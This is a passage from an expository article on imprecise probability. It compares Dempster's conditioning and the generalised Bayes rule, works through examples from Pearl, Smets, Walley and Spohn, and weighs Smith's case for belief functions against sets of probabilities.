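The generalised Bayes rule avoids sure loss, but if A starts with a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, the rule leaves both values unchanged after one learns any B with a positive belief. The geometric rule also leaves them unchanged. Tom's case was similar, although "not Phil" started with a belief of 0. Gong and Meng observe that avoiding sure loss and being able to learn from complete ignorance both look like basic requirements, yet none of the three rules meets both.

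This is a serious problem for anyone who adopted belief functions so that they could start from the vacuous belief function. Under the generalised Bayes rule, they can rule out answers but never gain graded support for those that remain.

The rule can also give a different result when one learns two things separately instead of together. Suppose there are four suspects, with a mass of 1/3 on each of {Ann}, {Carl, Ed} and {Dora, Ed}. Clearing Dora and Ed together gives a belief of 1/2 that Ann is guilty. But clearing Ed first gives a belief of 1/3 that Ann is guilty and a plausibility of 1/2 that Carl is. Clearing Dora next gives a belief of (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/2), or 0.4, that Ann is guilty. Dempster's conditioning gives 1/2 either way.

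The generalised Bayes rule goes wrong because the belief function after the first step no longer records which probabilities it came from. It allows Ann to have probability 1/3 while Carl has 1/2, a combination that none of the conditioned probabilities contained. Storing the whole set and conditioning its members would give 1/2 either way. Fagin and Halpern accept that belief functions are easier to calculate with but can lose information in this way.

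How much sure loss and dilation matter depends on how the numbers are used. Gong and Meng argue that if they are betting prices, a sure loss is intolerable, but dilation only keeps a player out of some bets. If they are estimates of an unknown probability, dilation is worrying because estimates ought to improve, whereas a sure loss may be harmless because two valid statistical intervals need not overlap. That last point doesn't apply to the prisoner, because the original 1/3 is a known chance and not an estimate, so 1/2 can't be right after both answers.

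### Pearl's sandwiches

Pearl made the sure loss the centre of his criticism of updating with belief functions. He appealed to what he calls the sandwich principle: if two opposite assumptions give a proposition two different degrees of belief, its degree of belief without either assumption should lie between them. Dempster's conditioning violates this principle by giving a degree of belief of 1/2 under each assumption when the degree of belief without either is 1/3.

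In Pearl's other example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich and will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter tosses a fair coin and says "ham" for heads and "turkey" for tails. Neither result guarantees that the guess is right, so the belief that Paul will win is 0. If Paul learns that the sandwich is ham, Dempster's conditioning raises this belief to 1/2, because heads now guarantees a win. Learning that it is turkey has the same effect. The division by Pl(B) can't explain the increase, because there is no conflict to remove. Pearl attributes it to the meaning of belief as the probability that the evidence proves a proposition.

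Paul would naturally say that he has a 50% chance from the start, because the coin has nothing to do with the sandwich. The generalised Bayes rule also fails to give this answer. It leaves the interval at 0 to 1 even after Paul sees the sandwich, because the compatible probabilities include some in which the coin and the sandwich always match. Both rules start from a belief function that omits the independence of the coin and the sandwich, and Pearl shows that no belief function can express that independence while leaving the sandwich's filling completely open.

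Pearl also connects his principle with Savage's sure-thing principle, under which someone who would choose the same action after every possible result of an experiment should choose it without running the experiment. Suppose a prisoner would attempt an escape at one chance of survival but not at another. Under Dempster's conditioning, he might plan to wait, ask the jailer a useless question, and then change his plan whatever the answer. He would therefore pay for worthless information. Fagin and Halpern show that their rule avoids this reversal, because if the belief in A is at least x whether one learns B or ¬B, it was already at least x beforehand.

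Pearl presents Smets's reply in *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*. Smets accepted 1/2 for the prisoner and rejected the sandwich principle. In one of his counterexamples, somebody will pick a killer from three candidates by an unknown method. Each candidate independently chooses a weapon, with a probability of 0.2 for a gun and 0.8 for a knife. The belief that the killer will use a gun is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, because a gun is certain only if all three candidates choose one. Yet learning who the killer is would raise that belief to 0.2, whichever candidate it was.

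Smets defends the 0.008 by supposing that whoever picks the killer might prefer knives and look at the weapons first. That is a fair reason for caution if it could happen. Pearl then asks what the belief should be if we know that the killer was chosen before the weapons. The answer is surely 0.2, but the original belief function cannot represent this knowledge. An analyst could put masses of 0.2 and 0.8 directly on "gun" and "knife", but would have to recognize the need before starting the calculation.

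In the prisoner example, Smets suggested reading belief as the probability that something happens even in the worst case. Pearl objected that prisoner a's chance ranges from 0 to 1/2 depending on the jailer's habit, so the worst case and the best case can't both be 1/2. Dubois and Prade also defended the 1/2, arguing that a began with three equally likely possibilities and now has two. But those two are no longer equally likely, because the jailer could have named c but would never have named a.

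### Two views of belief

*Two Views of Belief* (Halpern and Fagin, 1990) argues that such problems come from confusing two uses of belief functions. On one view, a belief function is a generalised probability, which represents what a person thinks after taking everything into account. A person who learns something new should update it with the generalised Bayes rule. On the other view, a belief function represents a piece of evidence, which turns a person's earlier probabilities into new ones. Dempster's rule is suitable for combining this evidence with other evidence or with a prior, but updating the evidence itself makes no sense.

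On the second view, the evidence must include the jailer's choice to say "b" as well as the fact that b will die. The jailer was certain to say "b" if c is the survivor and had probability α of saying it if a is, so the plausibilities should be 1 for c, α for a and 0 for b. If the jailer chooses at random when a is the survivor, α is 1/2, and a mass function with 1/2 on {c} and 1/2 on {a, c} has these plausibilities. Combining it with the prior of 1/3 for each prisoner by Dempster's rule gives 1/3 for a and 2/3 for c, the same as Bayes's theorem. If a uses only the fact that b will die, the mass function puts 1 on {a, c}, so a and c both have a plausibility of 1, and combining this with the prior gives each a chance of 1/2.

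So the distinction rules out the figure of 1/2, which comes from the wrong rule on the first view and from a poor description of the evidence on the second. It doesn't settle what a should think when α is unknown. Someone who holds the first view gets the dilated interval from 0 to 1/2, and someone who holds the second can't write down the plausibility of a without choosing a value for α.

A variant of Pearl's makes this gap harder to ignore. (He has one prisoner condemned and two released, but the reasoning is the same.) Prisoner a asks a thousand jailers who know nothing of each other, and all of them say "b". The obvious explanation is that none of them could say "c", because c is the survivor. Dempster's conditioning on the answers still gives a chance of 1/2, and the generalised Bayes rule still gives 0 to 1/2, since every jailer might have a habit of saying "b". If each jailer chooses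 at random when both answers are true, even ten such answers reduce a's chance to 1/1,025. Dempster's rule also gives this figure if we represent each answer by the mass function with 1/2 on {c} and 1/2 on {a, c}.

Gong and Meng suggest a different test, choosing the rule according to what the message means. A boxer is to fight a wrestler, and we know nothing about their chances. Somebody also tosses a fair coin. A witness reports that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. If the witness merely saw both results, nothing follows about the boxer's chance, and the generalised Bayes interval of 0 to 1 seems right. The generalised Bayes rule also dilates the coin's chance of heads from 1/2 to the same interval, as in the philosopher Roger White's painted coin example (discussed in a later section). But if the witness means that the coin decides the fight, the boxer's chance should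 be 1/2, which is the value Dempster's conditioning gives. The jailer's answer in the prison example is a report of the first kind, so this test also favours the generalised Bayes rule there.

Smets's belief functions fit neither of Halpern and Fagin's descriptions. They represent a person's whole state of opinion, but he denies that they are bounds on a probability, and he updates them by Dempster's conditioning. He can therefore reject Halpern and Fagin's account of when each rule applies, but he then has to defend the 1/2 as an opinion to act on.

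That becomes difficult if a is offered the chance to exchange fates with c, an offer Gong and Meng borrow from the Monty Hall problem. Under the generalised Bayes rule, a's chance is at most 1/2 and c's is at least 1/2, so the exchange can't hurt. If the jailer chooses at random, the exchange raises a's chance from 1/3 to 2/3. Gong and Meng recommend it whichever rule a follows. Yet Dempster's conditioning gives both prisoners exactly 1/2, so a prisoner who relied on it would have no reason to give up anything for the exchange.

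## Sets of probabilities, possibility measures and ranking functions compared

The generalised Bayes rule conditions every precise probability compatible with a belief function. Isaac Levi and Bas van Fraassen both defend an approach that does without the belief function and represents a person's state of opinion directly as a set of precise probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each have a complete opinion. When the person learns that B is true, they take every probability in the set that gives B a positive value and condition it on B in the ordinary way.

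The lower and upper probabilities of A are the lowest and highest values (strictly, the infimum and supremum) that the probability measures in the set assign to A. Since each measure's values for A and ¬A sum to 1, the upper probability of A is 1 minus the lower probability of ¬A, just as Pl(A) is 1 minus Bel(¬A).

### Belief functions as lower probabilities

Every belief function is the lower probability of its compatible probabilities. To construct a compatible probability, we divide the mass of each focal set among the set's own members, in any proportions. Two facts then give the result:

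1. However we divide the masses, the mass of a focal set inside A stays inside A. So P(A) ≥ Bel(A).
2. A focal set that isn't inside A has a member outside A. If we give all its mass to that member, and do the same for every such set, then P(A) = Bel(A).

*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) adds that this method produces all the compatible probabilities. To see why, suppose that P(A) is at least Bel(A) for every set A of answers. We want to divide each focal set's mass among its members so that each answer x receives exactly P(x). By a standard theorem about transport problems, this is possible if no set A is forced to receive more than P(A). The only masses forced to end up in A are those on focal sets inside it, and their total is Bel(A), which is at most P(A) by assumption.

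*Visions of a generalized probability theory* describes a way to find the most extreme members of the set. We put the answers in some order and give each focal set's mass to whichever of its members comes first. The earlier mass function on {a, b, c}, with seven focal sets, has six extreme members:

| Order | P(a) | P(b) | P(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| a, c, b | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
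| b, a, c | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| b, c, a | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| c, a, b | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| c, b, a | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

All the other compatible probabilities are weighted averages of these. The lowest and highest numbers in each column are the belief and plausibility of that answer. Some compatible probabilities make a more probable than c and others make it less probable, which is why the evidence didn't clearly favour either.

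### Three results, none above one half

The converse is false, because some sets have a lower probability that isn't a belief function. Suppose a football match can end in a win, a draw or a loss for the home team, and someone judges only that no result has a probability above 1/2. The lower probability is then the capacity v from earlier, which assigns 0 to each single result and 1/2 to each pair. It isn't a belief function, because it fails the inequality for three propositions.

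If a belief function treats the three results alike and does not exceed these values, it comes closest to them by putting a mass of 1/3 on each pair. Each result then has a plausibility of 2/3, so a win could have a probability of 2/3, which the person had ruled out.

### What the two numbers leave out

Even a complete list of lower and upper probabilities can omit part of a person's opinion. Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, imagines someone who makes three judgements about a football match: the home team will probably not win, a win is at least as probable as a draw, and a draw is at least as probable as a loss. The set of probabilities that fit has three corners:

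| Corner | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

A win therefore has a probability between 1/3 and 1/2, a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and a loss between 0 and 1/3. But these ranges also allow a probability of 1/3 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 1/6 for a loss, which contradicts the second judgement. The set of all probabilities within the ranges is larger than the original set, although both have the same lower and upper probabilities for every proposition.

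The difference affects what the person should think after learning more. If the match wasn't lost, the original set gives a win a probability between 1/2 and 2/3. The larger set gives a range from 2/5 to 2/3, so the person would no longer be committed to thinking a win at least as probable as a draw. (These lower probabilities aren't a belief function either, since inversion gives the whole frame a mass of −1/12.)

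How much information is lost depends on which numbers one keeps. In Ellsberg's urn, black and yellow each have a probability between 0 and 2/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that these two ranges omit the fact that the two probabilities must add up to 2/3. The belief function for the urn includes this fact, because it gives "black or yellow" a belief and a plausibility of 2/3. The fact is lost only if one reports values for each colour separately and leaves out those for "black or yellow".

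Independence is harder to preserve. Suppose a bent coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and a set contains just the two corresponding probabilities for a series of tosses, under each of which the tosses are independent. Their equally weighted average gives heads a probability of 0.5 on each toss, but it gives two heads in a row a probability of (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, not the 0.25 that independence would require. Adding this average to the set changes no lower or upper probability, because an average never lies outside the range of the numbers averaged. But the enlarged set no longer represents the judgement that the tosses are independent.

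Levi would require the average to be in the set. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he sees averages as possible ways to resolve the members' disagreement, which someone who suspends judgement shouldn't rule out. The encyclopedia describes this as unintuitive when everyone on the committee agrees that the coin is bent and disagrees only about which way. The average makes sense as the opinion of someone who gives each direction of bias a probability of 1/2, since the first toss is then evidence about the second. But the two original members don't imply this further opinion.

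Walley shows that the choice of framework also affects the conclusions drawn from testimony. Suppose one witness says that a getaway car was red, another says that its driver was a woman, and each has a reliability of 1/2. The probability that the two statements are both true or both false then depends on the framework.

| What is treated as independent | Lower probability of "both true or both false" |
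|---|---|
| The reliability of the witnesses (Dempster's rule) | 1/4 |
| The facts, in the sense that learning one leaves the lower and upper probabilities of the other unchanged | 1/3 |
| The facts, under every probability in the set | 1/2 |

Dempster's rule puts a mass of 1/4 on each of "red car and woman", "red car", "woman" and the whole frame. Only the first implies that the two statements, "red car" and "woman", have the same truth value. One compatible probability gives 1/4 to both being true, 1/2 to only "red car" being true and 1/4 to only "woman" being true. Under this probability, learning that the car was red lowers the probability of a woman driver from 1/2 to 1/3, so the car's colour and the driver's sex aren't independent. This is consistent, because independent witnesses can report on connected facts. But a person who also thinks the facts are independent needs a set of probabilities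 to express this. Walley thinks it is unclear which of the three models is best in practice.

### Lower probabilities as buying prices

Walley regards the set of probabilities as a mathematical representation of your opinion, although some people find it odd to describe one person's opinion as a set of many. He explains the numbers as prices for bets. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. The lower probability of A is the highest price you would pay for the ticket (strictly, the supremum of such prices), and the upper probability is the lowest price at which you would sell it. Between the two prices, you aren't committed to buying or selling. Walley states the prices in units of value to you to avoid complications about attitudes to money.

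Prices are coherent if you can't combine acceptable transactions to show that you should pay more for some ticket than you said you would. Consider again the capacities that give each single result 0 and each pair of results the same value t:

- If t = 0.7, you would pay 70p for a ticket on each pair. The three tickets cost £2.10, and exactly two of them will pay, so you are certain to lose 10p.
- If t = 0.6, tickets on "win or draw" and "win or loss" cost £1.20 together. They pay £2 for a win and £1 otherwise, which is the same as a certain £1 plus a ticket on a win. You have in effect paid 20p for that last ticket, although your stated price for it was 0.
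- If t = 0.5, the same two tickets cost £1, so you get the ticket on a win for nothing, which agrees with your stated price.

The first set of prices leads to a sure loss, and the second avoids one but is still incoherent. The third is coherent, and its values are those of the person who thinks no result has a probability above 1/2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, prices are coherent exactly when they are the lower probabilities of some set of precise probabilities. Belief functions therefore always give coherent prices.

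Walley extends the idea from tickets on propositions to any gamble, meaning a reward that depends on the true answer. He calls the highest buying price for a gamble its lower prevision. Lower previsions recover the lost judgement about the football match, because they differ between the two sets even though the lower probabilities are the same. Suppose a gamble pays £1 if the home team wins, costs £1 if they draw and pays nothing if they lose. Under the original set, its lowest expected value is 0, so you would accept it if someone paid you any amount, however small. Under the larger set, its lowest expected value is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, so you might want nearly 17p to accept it.

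Walley denies that a lower probability is generally a bound on some unknown true probability, and he agrees with Shafer that this is a bad way to interpret belief functions. He also answers the complaint that giving two numbers requires twice as much precision as giving one. We can say that Aristotle lived between 400 and 300 BC without knowing exactly when he was born or died, and the ends of a price range can be just as rough.

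He goes further and argues that Shafer's coded messages commit their user to buying prices. If you would bet on a code at its known chance, you should be willing to bet at the same rate on whatever the message implies. Smets treats the lower-probability reading as only one of several interpretations of belief functions, and blames much of the confusion in the literature on calling them all "Dempster–Shafer theory".

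### The order of generality

Each framework in the table includes those above it as special cases and can also represent the example beside it, which the framework directly above can't.

| Framework | Example that requires it |
|---|---|
| Precise probabilities | A fair coin |
| Belief functions | An urn whose black and yellow balls are in unknown proportion |
| 2-monotone capacities | No result of a match has a probability above 1/2 |
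| Coherent lower probabilities | Two tosses of a fair coin that may be linked |
| Coherent lower previsions | A win is at least as probable as a draw, in Walley's match |
| Sets of probabilities | Independent tosses of a coin with one of two biases |

In the fourth example, from Walley, each of two tosses lands heads with probability exactly 1/2, but nobody knows how the tosses are related. The probability of at least one head may be as low as 1/2, if the tosses always match, and the probability of two heads may be as low as 0, if they always differ. The two-proposition inequality would require 1/2 ≥ 1/2 + 1/2 − 0, which is false. Such an example needs at least four answers, because with only three, every coherent lower probability is 2-monotone.

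Lower previsions are less general than sets of probabilities because they can't distinguish a set from the larger one that also includes all averages of its members. Adding these averages never changes the lowest expected value of a gamble, but a set can express the judgement that tosses are independent only if it leaves them out.

More general frameworks are harder to use. A belief function on a frame with three answers has at most seven masses, whereas a set of probabilities may have any number of corners. In *Reasoning with random sets*, Cuzzolin (2024) also considers it an advantage that belief functions still assign numbers to propositions, which Walley's theory has to replace with gambles. Walley sees no good reason to accept the restriction to belief functions. Whether the evidence ever justifies that restriction is a separate question from what each framework can express.

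### Possibility and necessity

Possibility theory is more restrictive than belief function theory. Lotfi Zadeh developed it in 1978 to represent vague information such as "Mary is young", and Didier Dubois and Henri Prade later extended it. A possibility measure Π gives each answer a degree of possibility from 0 to 1, with at least one answer getting 1. A proposition is as possible as its most possible answer, and it is necessary to the extent that its negation isn't possible:

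Π(A) = the highest degree of possibility of any answer in A

N(A) = 1 − Π(¬A)

Therefore, Π(A ∪ B) is the larger of Π(A) and Π(B), and N(A ∩ B) is the smaller of N(A) and N(B). On a finite frame, Π and N are the plausibility and belief functions whose focal sets are nested.

Suppose we learn only that Mary is young. Walley makes every age up to 15 fully possible and lets the degree fall evenly to 0 at 40. If we group the ages into four bands and give each band the degree of its most possible age, we get:

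| Mary's age | Degree of possibility | Nested focal set | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 1 | Under 20 | 0.2 |
| 20 to 29 | 0.8 | Under 30 | 0.4 |
| 30 to 39 | 0.4 | Under 40 | 0.4 |
| 40 or over | 0 | Whole frame | 0 |

Each mass is the difference between one degree of possibility and the next. "At least 30" has a possibility of 0.4 and a necessity of 0, while "under 30" has a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Walley points out that the numbers depend on context, since Mary might be young to be walking or young to be retiring.

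The economist G. L. S. Shackle had described the same structure in 1949 in terms of potential surprise, the degree to which a person would be surprised if a proposition turned out to be true. A proposition's potential surprise equals the necessity of its negation. With the numbers in the table, the potential surprise of learning that Mary is at least 30 is 0.6. A person can find a proposition completely unsurprising without believing it, because its negation may be equally unsurprising.

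Dempster's rule handles conditioning better than the generalised Bayes rule in this example. Suppose we learn that Mary is at least five. The generalised Bayes rule makes every age from 5 up to 40 fully possible, so we lose nearly everything we learned from "Mary is young". This happens because ages under five were fully possible, which gave "at least five" a necessity of 0. Dempster's rule leaves the degrees of possibility for the remaining ages unchanged. Walley usually criticises Dempster's rule, but he calls its answer in this case "arguably more reasonable".

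The main weakness of possibility measures is that they can't represent evidence for both a proposition and its negation, since at least one of the two always has a necessity of 0. For the same reason, they can't represent a fair coin. At least one of heads and tails must have a possibility of 1, so if we treat them alike, both do. A coin that has proved fair over a million tosses therefore gets the same possibility measure as one that nobody has examined.

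Combining two vague reports can also produce an opinion that no possibility measure can represent. Suppose Mary is probably under 40 and probably over 10, where "probably" means with a probability of at least 1/2. Then "ten or under" and "40 or over" each have an upper probability of 1/2, but their union has an upper probability of 1. A possibility measure would have to give the union 1/2. A belief function can represent this opinion by putting a mass of 1/2 on each of the overlapping sets "under 40" and "over 10".

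### Ranking functions and plain belief

People often just believe things, such as that Vienna is the capital of Austria, without attaching a degree. This plain belief is difficult to define in terms of Bel. If believing A means having a degree of belief above 0.99, then in a fair lottery with a thousand tickets, a person believes of each ticket that it will lose but doesn't believe that they all will. If any degree above 0 is enough, a person with two contradictory witnesses believes both "male" and "female". Requiring a degree of 1 avoids both problems, but then ¬A has a plausibility of 0, and Dempster's conditioning is undefined if the person later learns that A is false.

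The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn designed ranking functions to represent plain belief and the way it changes. A ranking function κ gives each proposition a degree of disbelief, which is a whole number or infinity:

- κ(Ω) = 0 and κ(∅) = ∞.
- κ(A ∪ B) is the smaller of κ(A) and κ(B).

A rank of 0 means that the person doesn't disbelieve the proposition. To believe A is to disbelieve ¬A, so a person believes A when κ(¬A) is above 0. If both A and ¬A have rank 0, the person suspends judgement.

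Beliefs defined this way are always consistent, because A and ¬A can't both have positive ranks when their union has rank 0. A person who believes A and believes B also believes "A and B", because the rank of its negation, "¬A or ¬B", is the smaller of the ranks of ¬A and ¬B, which are both positive.

The rank of B given A is κ(A ∩ B) − κ(A). Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn illustrate this in *Ranking Theory* with an animal called Tweetie. At first you have no idea whether Tweetie is a bird, but you don't think it is a penguin. You then learn, with firmness 2, that it is a bird, and later, with firmness 1, that it is a penguin.

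| Possibility | At first | After "bird" | After "penguin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, not a penguin, flies | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bird, not a penguin, can't fly | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Penguin, flies | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Penguin, can't fly | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Not a bird, flies | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Not a bird, can't fly | 0 | 2 | 3 |

(The table omits penguins that aren't birds, which always have a rank of at least 8.)

Learning "bird" with firmness 2 raises all the non-bird possibilities by 2. Only one possibility still has rank 0, so you believe that Tweetie is a bird that can fly. Learning "penguin" lowers the penguin possibilities by 1 and raises the others by 1. You now believe that Tweetie can't fly. The first ranks already implied this change, because the rank of "flies" given "penguin" was 4 − 1 = 3. The new ranks are again a ranking function, so you can keep revising your beliefs in the same way.

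The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that your whole-number rank for a proposition measures how many independent and minimally reliable people would have to assert it before you stopped disbelieving it.

Taking the negative logarithm of a possibility measure gives a ranking function, though its ranks may not be whole numbers. Full possibility becomes 0, impossibility becomes infinity, and the larger of two degrees of possibility becomes the smaller of two ranks. Dempster's conditioning divides plausibilities, so it becomes subtraction of ranks. The theories of belief functions and ranking functions therefore agree when the focal sets are nested and the evidence is certain, and believing a proposition outright can mean giving it a positive necessity.

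Belief functions and ranking functions disagree when the evidence is uncertain. In the earlier example, one witness said "male" with a reliability of 0.7 and another said "female" with a reliability of 0.6. Each report alone has nested focal sets, but after Dempster's rule "male" has a mass of 0.48 and "female" 0.31, and neither set lies inside the other. With ranks, if the first report raises "female" to 2 and the second raises "male" to 1, subtracting 1 from both so that the lower rank is 0 leaves "female" at 1. The person still believes "male", but less firmly than after the first report. This opinion is definite and consistent, but a single weaker witness would have produced the same one, so the ranks don't show that the evidence was contradictory. Kern-Isberner and colleagues likewise regard the different ways of changing belief as the reason ranking theory isn't just a part of belief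 function theory.

### The frameworks side by side

The word "plausibility" can cause confusion because Joseph Halpern uses "plausibility measure" for a much wider class of functions than the plausibility functions Pl. A plausibility measure need only give the impossible proposition the lowest value, give the certain proposition the highest, and never give a proposition a lower value than one that implies it. If its values are numbers from 0 to 1, it is also called a capacity. Precise probabilities, belief functions, possibility measures and Pl are all plausibility measures in Halpern's sense.

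| Framework | What it assigns | How it shows ignorance | How it absorbs evidence | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise probability | One number to each proposition | No separate way; often equal division | Conditioning | Having no opinion on how to divide belief between A and ¬A |
| Belief function | Masses to sets of answers | All the mass on the whole frame | Dempster's rule, or the generalised Bayes rule | "No result has a probability above 1/2" |
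| Set of probabilities | Several precise probabilities at once | Every probability is in the set | Conditioning each member | That some members deserve more weight than others |
| Possibility measure | A degree of possibility to each answer | Every answer fully possible | Dempster's conditioning, or other rules | A fair coin; support for both A and ¬A |
| Ranking function | A degree of disbelief to each proposition | Rank 0 for every possible answer | Raising and lowering ranks | A fair coin; support for both A and ¬A |

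## Do belief functions respect evidence better than sets of probabilities?

A set of probabilities and a belief function can both represent someone who has no view on how to divide belief between a proposition and its negation. Nicholas Smith, a philosopher in Sydney, argues in a 2022 paper that belief functions do this better. He agrees with critics that precise probabilities often go beyond the evidence, but thinks that Isaac Levi, James Joyce, Peter Walley and others were wrong to respond by replacing the single probability with a set. Nobody seems to have published a direct reply, but the people he criticises had already written much of what a reply would need.

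### Simplicity

For someone with no evidence about a coin, the belief function assigns a single mass of 1 to {heads, tails}. The corresponding set of probabilities contains every way of dividing 1 between heads and tails. Smith compares this set to a politician's speech, since its infinitely many members together convey nothing. In Ellsberg's urn, the belief function has two masses, and the set is again infinite. Smith concedes that sets can draw every distinction that belief functions can, and objects only that they do so in a roundabout way.

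An infinite set of probabilities can have a short description, though, so the number of members doesn't show how complicated the set is. "Every probability" is at least as short as "all the mass on the whole frame". The set for the urn has just two corners. Both give red 1/3, but one gives the remaining 2/3 to black and the other gives it to yellow.

Simplicity is also a reason to prefer one model over another only when both can express the opinion in question. The opinion that no result of the match has a probability above 1/2 takes one sentence to state and defines a set of probabilities, but no belief function can express it. *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley, 1999) gives examples to show that belief functions are not general enough for some common types of uncertainty. Pearl similarly complained that, in practice, analysts often know things, such as independence,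 that a belief function can't represent. Smith's argument from simplicity works for the cases he discusses, total ignorance and testimony, but it doesn't extend far beyond them.

### Reading the numbers

Smith next argues that Bel(A) can be read directly as the strength of the evidence for A. He thinks nobody has satisfactorily explained how to read a person's opinion from a set of probabilities.

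Anna Mahtani's survey *Imprecise Probabilities* sets out the usual explanation, that whatever holds for every member of the set holds for the person. If every member assigns a higher probability to snow in London on New Year's Day than to snow at midsummer, the person is more confident of the former. If the members disagree, the question of which is more probable has no answer for that person. The rule can cover comparisons and bounds but not everything the members have in common, because every member assigns a precise probability to snow on New Year's Day and the person doesn't. Walley's buying prices avoid this difficulty, since they define an opinion by what someone would pay.

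A defender of sets could also follow Smith and read the lower probability of A as the support for A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such a reading, in which the gap between the lower and upper probabilities measures how much the evidence leaves undecided. Smith replies that someone who cares only about the lower probabilities should drop the set and keep the belief function. That is fair if those lower probabilities form a belief function. But most defenders of sets also want to keep judgements such as "a win is at least as probable as a draw", which the lower probabilities alone may not preserve.

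Smith's own reading also has a gap, which one of his referees found. Suppose you have no evidence about a coin, so your belief that it will land tails at midday is 0. At midday you see it land heads. Your belief in tails is still 0, although you now have conclusive evidence about whether it landed tails. Smith answers that this is correct, because you gained evidence for heads and none for tails, and your belief in heads rose from 0 to 1.

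The answer is right as an account of support. But tails was an open possibility before midday and isn't one afterwards, and Bel(tails) doesn't reflect that change. The change appears only in Bel(heads) and in the plausibility of tails, which fell from 1 to 0. Smith argues only in terms of Bel. If plausibility is included, a belief function needs two numbers to describe an attitude to one proposition, as a set of probabilities does.

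### The recording and the biased coin

The same omission affects the example Smith uses to show that belief functions can do something that sets of probabilities can't. A detective has no idea who committed a crime. She has bugged ten places, including the scene, and hears a woman's voice on the recording, but a programming error has mixed up the bugs, so there is only a 10% chance that the voice comes from the crime scene. If it does, a woman did it, and if it doesn't, the detective still has no idea who did. So a mass of 0.1 goes to "a woman did it" and the other 0.9 stays on the whole frame.

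In another version there is no recording, and the detective learns instead that a crime syndicate tossed a biased coin to choose between a woman and a man, with a 10% chance of choosing the woman. The remaining 0.9 now supports "a man did it", because the syndicate chose the man if the coin landed the other way.

| Evidence | Bel(woman) | Pl(woman) | Bel(man) | Pl(man) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
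| Recording | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Biased coin | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Smith says that only the belief function can represent the effect of the recording, which raises belief in "a woman did it" and leaves belief in "a man did it" unchanged. He argues that each probability function in a set must give a proposition and its negation values that add up to 1, so if the lowest value for "woman" goes up, the highest value for "man" must come down.

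That is true, and it is also true of belief and plausibility. The recording lowers the plausibility of "man" from 1 to 0.9 and raises the belief in "woman" by the same amount. In the set of probabilities compatible with the belief function, the probability of "woman" ranges from 0.1 to 1 and that of "man" from 0 to 0.9. The lower probability of "man" is 0 both before and after the recording, and so is the belief in "man".

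Smith foresees this answer and replies that defenders of sets don't want to reduce a set to its lowest values, since they insist that it contains more. But a set still has a lowest value for each proposition, whatever else it contains. The disagreement is about whether to call the lower number or the whole range a "degree of belief". The recording does seem to bear on "a man did it", since there is a 10% chance that it proves that claim false.

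Defenders of sets of probabilities don't need to deny that evidence can partly support a proposition without supporting its negation. Smith, who traces this idea to Leibniz and Bernoulli, warns that they would struggle to do so.

Sets of probabilities have trouble getting from the first row of the table to the second. Suppose the detective starts with every probability from 0 to 1 for "woman" and conditions each one on what she heard. A probability of 0 stays at 0, because if a man did it, the voice came from one of the other nine places. The range after the recording is therefore still 0 to 1. She could adopt the range from 0.1 to 1 directly, as a summary of what the recording supports, but conditioning alone won't produce it.

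### Why build opinions out of precise probabilities?

Smith also attacks the reasons people give for using sets in the first place. He quotes versions of one argument from Levi, Joyce, Mark Kaplan and Bas van Fraassen. It goes roughly like this:

1. The evidence rules out some precise probabilities.
2. It leaves more than one.
3. Nothing justifies picking one of those that are left.
4. So the right state of opinion is the set of all those that are left.

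The conclusion doesn't follow from the three premises. Someone who accepts them could adopt a single belief function instead, and say that the evidence rules out the probabilities incompatible with that function. Step 4 also requires assuming that any representation of uncertainty must be built from precise probabilities.

Smith compares this with a debate about vague words. The Australian outback has no single correct sharp boundary, and some philosophers conclude that the word "outback" has a set of sharp boundaries. They too must exclude an alternative, a single blurred boundary. David Lewis gave them a reason: the world contains many regions with different precise borders, and nobody has bothered to choose among them, but it contains no region with an imprecise border. Smith finds no comparable reason in the literature on probability. For Kaplan, one attraction of sets is that each member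 is an orthodox Bayesian opinion, which keeps the new theory close to the old one. Smith replies that belief functions stay closer, because they only drop the requirement that mass go only to single answers.

He even uses one of Levi's principles against him. Levi holds that someone who can't choose between several acceptable options should take an option that expresses suspense between them, if there is one. A single belief function could be that option.

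The objection succeeds against the four-step argument, but there are better arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes one that starts from comparisons between options or propositions and allows some to be missing, because a reasonable person may have no view on which of two things is more probable. If the remaining axioms are requirements of reason, each way of filling in the missing comparisons corresponds to a precise probability, and the set contains all these probabilities. The probabilities therefore come from the axioms for complete opinions. Smith quotes Richard Jeffrey's version of the idea and thinks it leaves the same gap. To maintain that the gap remains, however, a defender of belief functions has to say which of the axioms a complete opinion may violate.

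Walley derives the set of probabilities from coherent buying prices, so he doesn't begin with probabilities either. This derivation provides the reason demanded, at least for anyone who accepts that opinions should guide bets in this way.

It also lets Walley ask in return why an opinion must consist of non-negative masses, since belief functions give only some of the coherent prices. Smith would answer that evidence arrives in portions, each supporting some proposition. This fits a witness or a bugging device very well, but it is much harder to say which portions of evidence would add up to "no result has a probability above 1/2".

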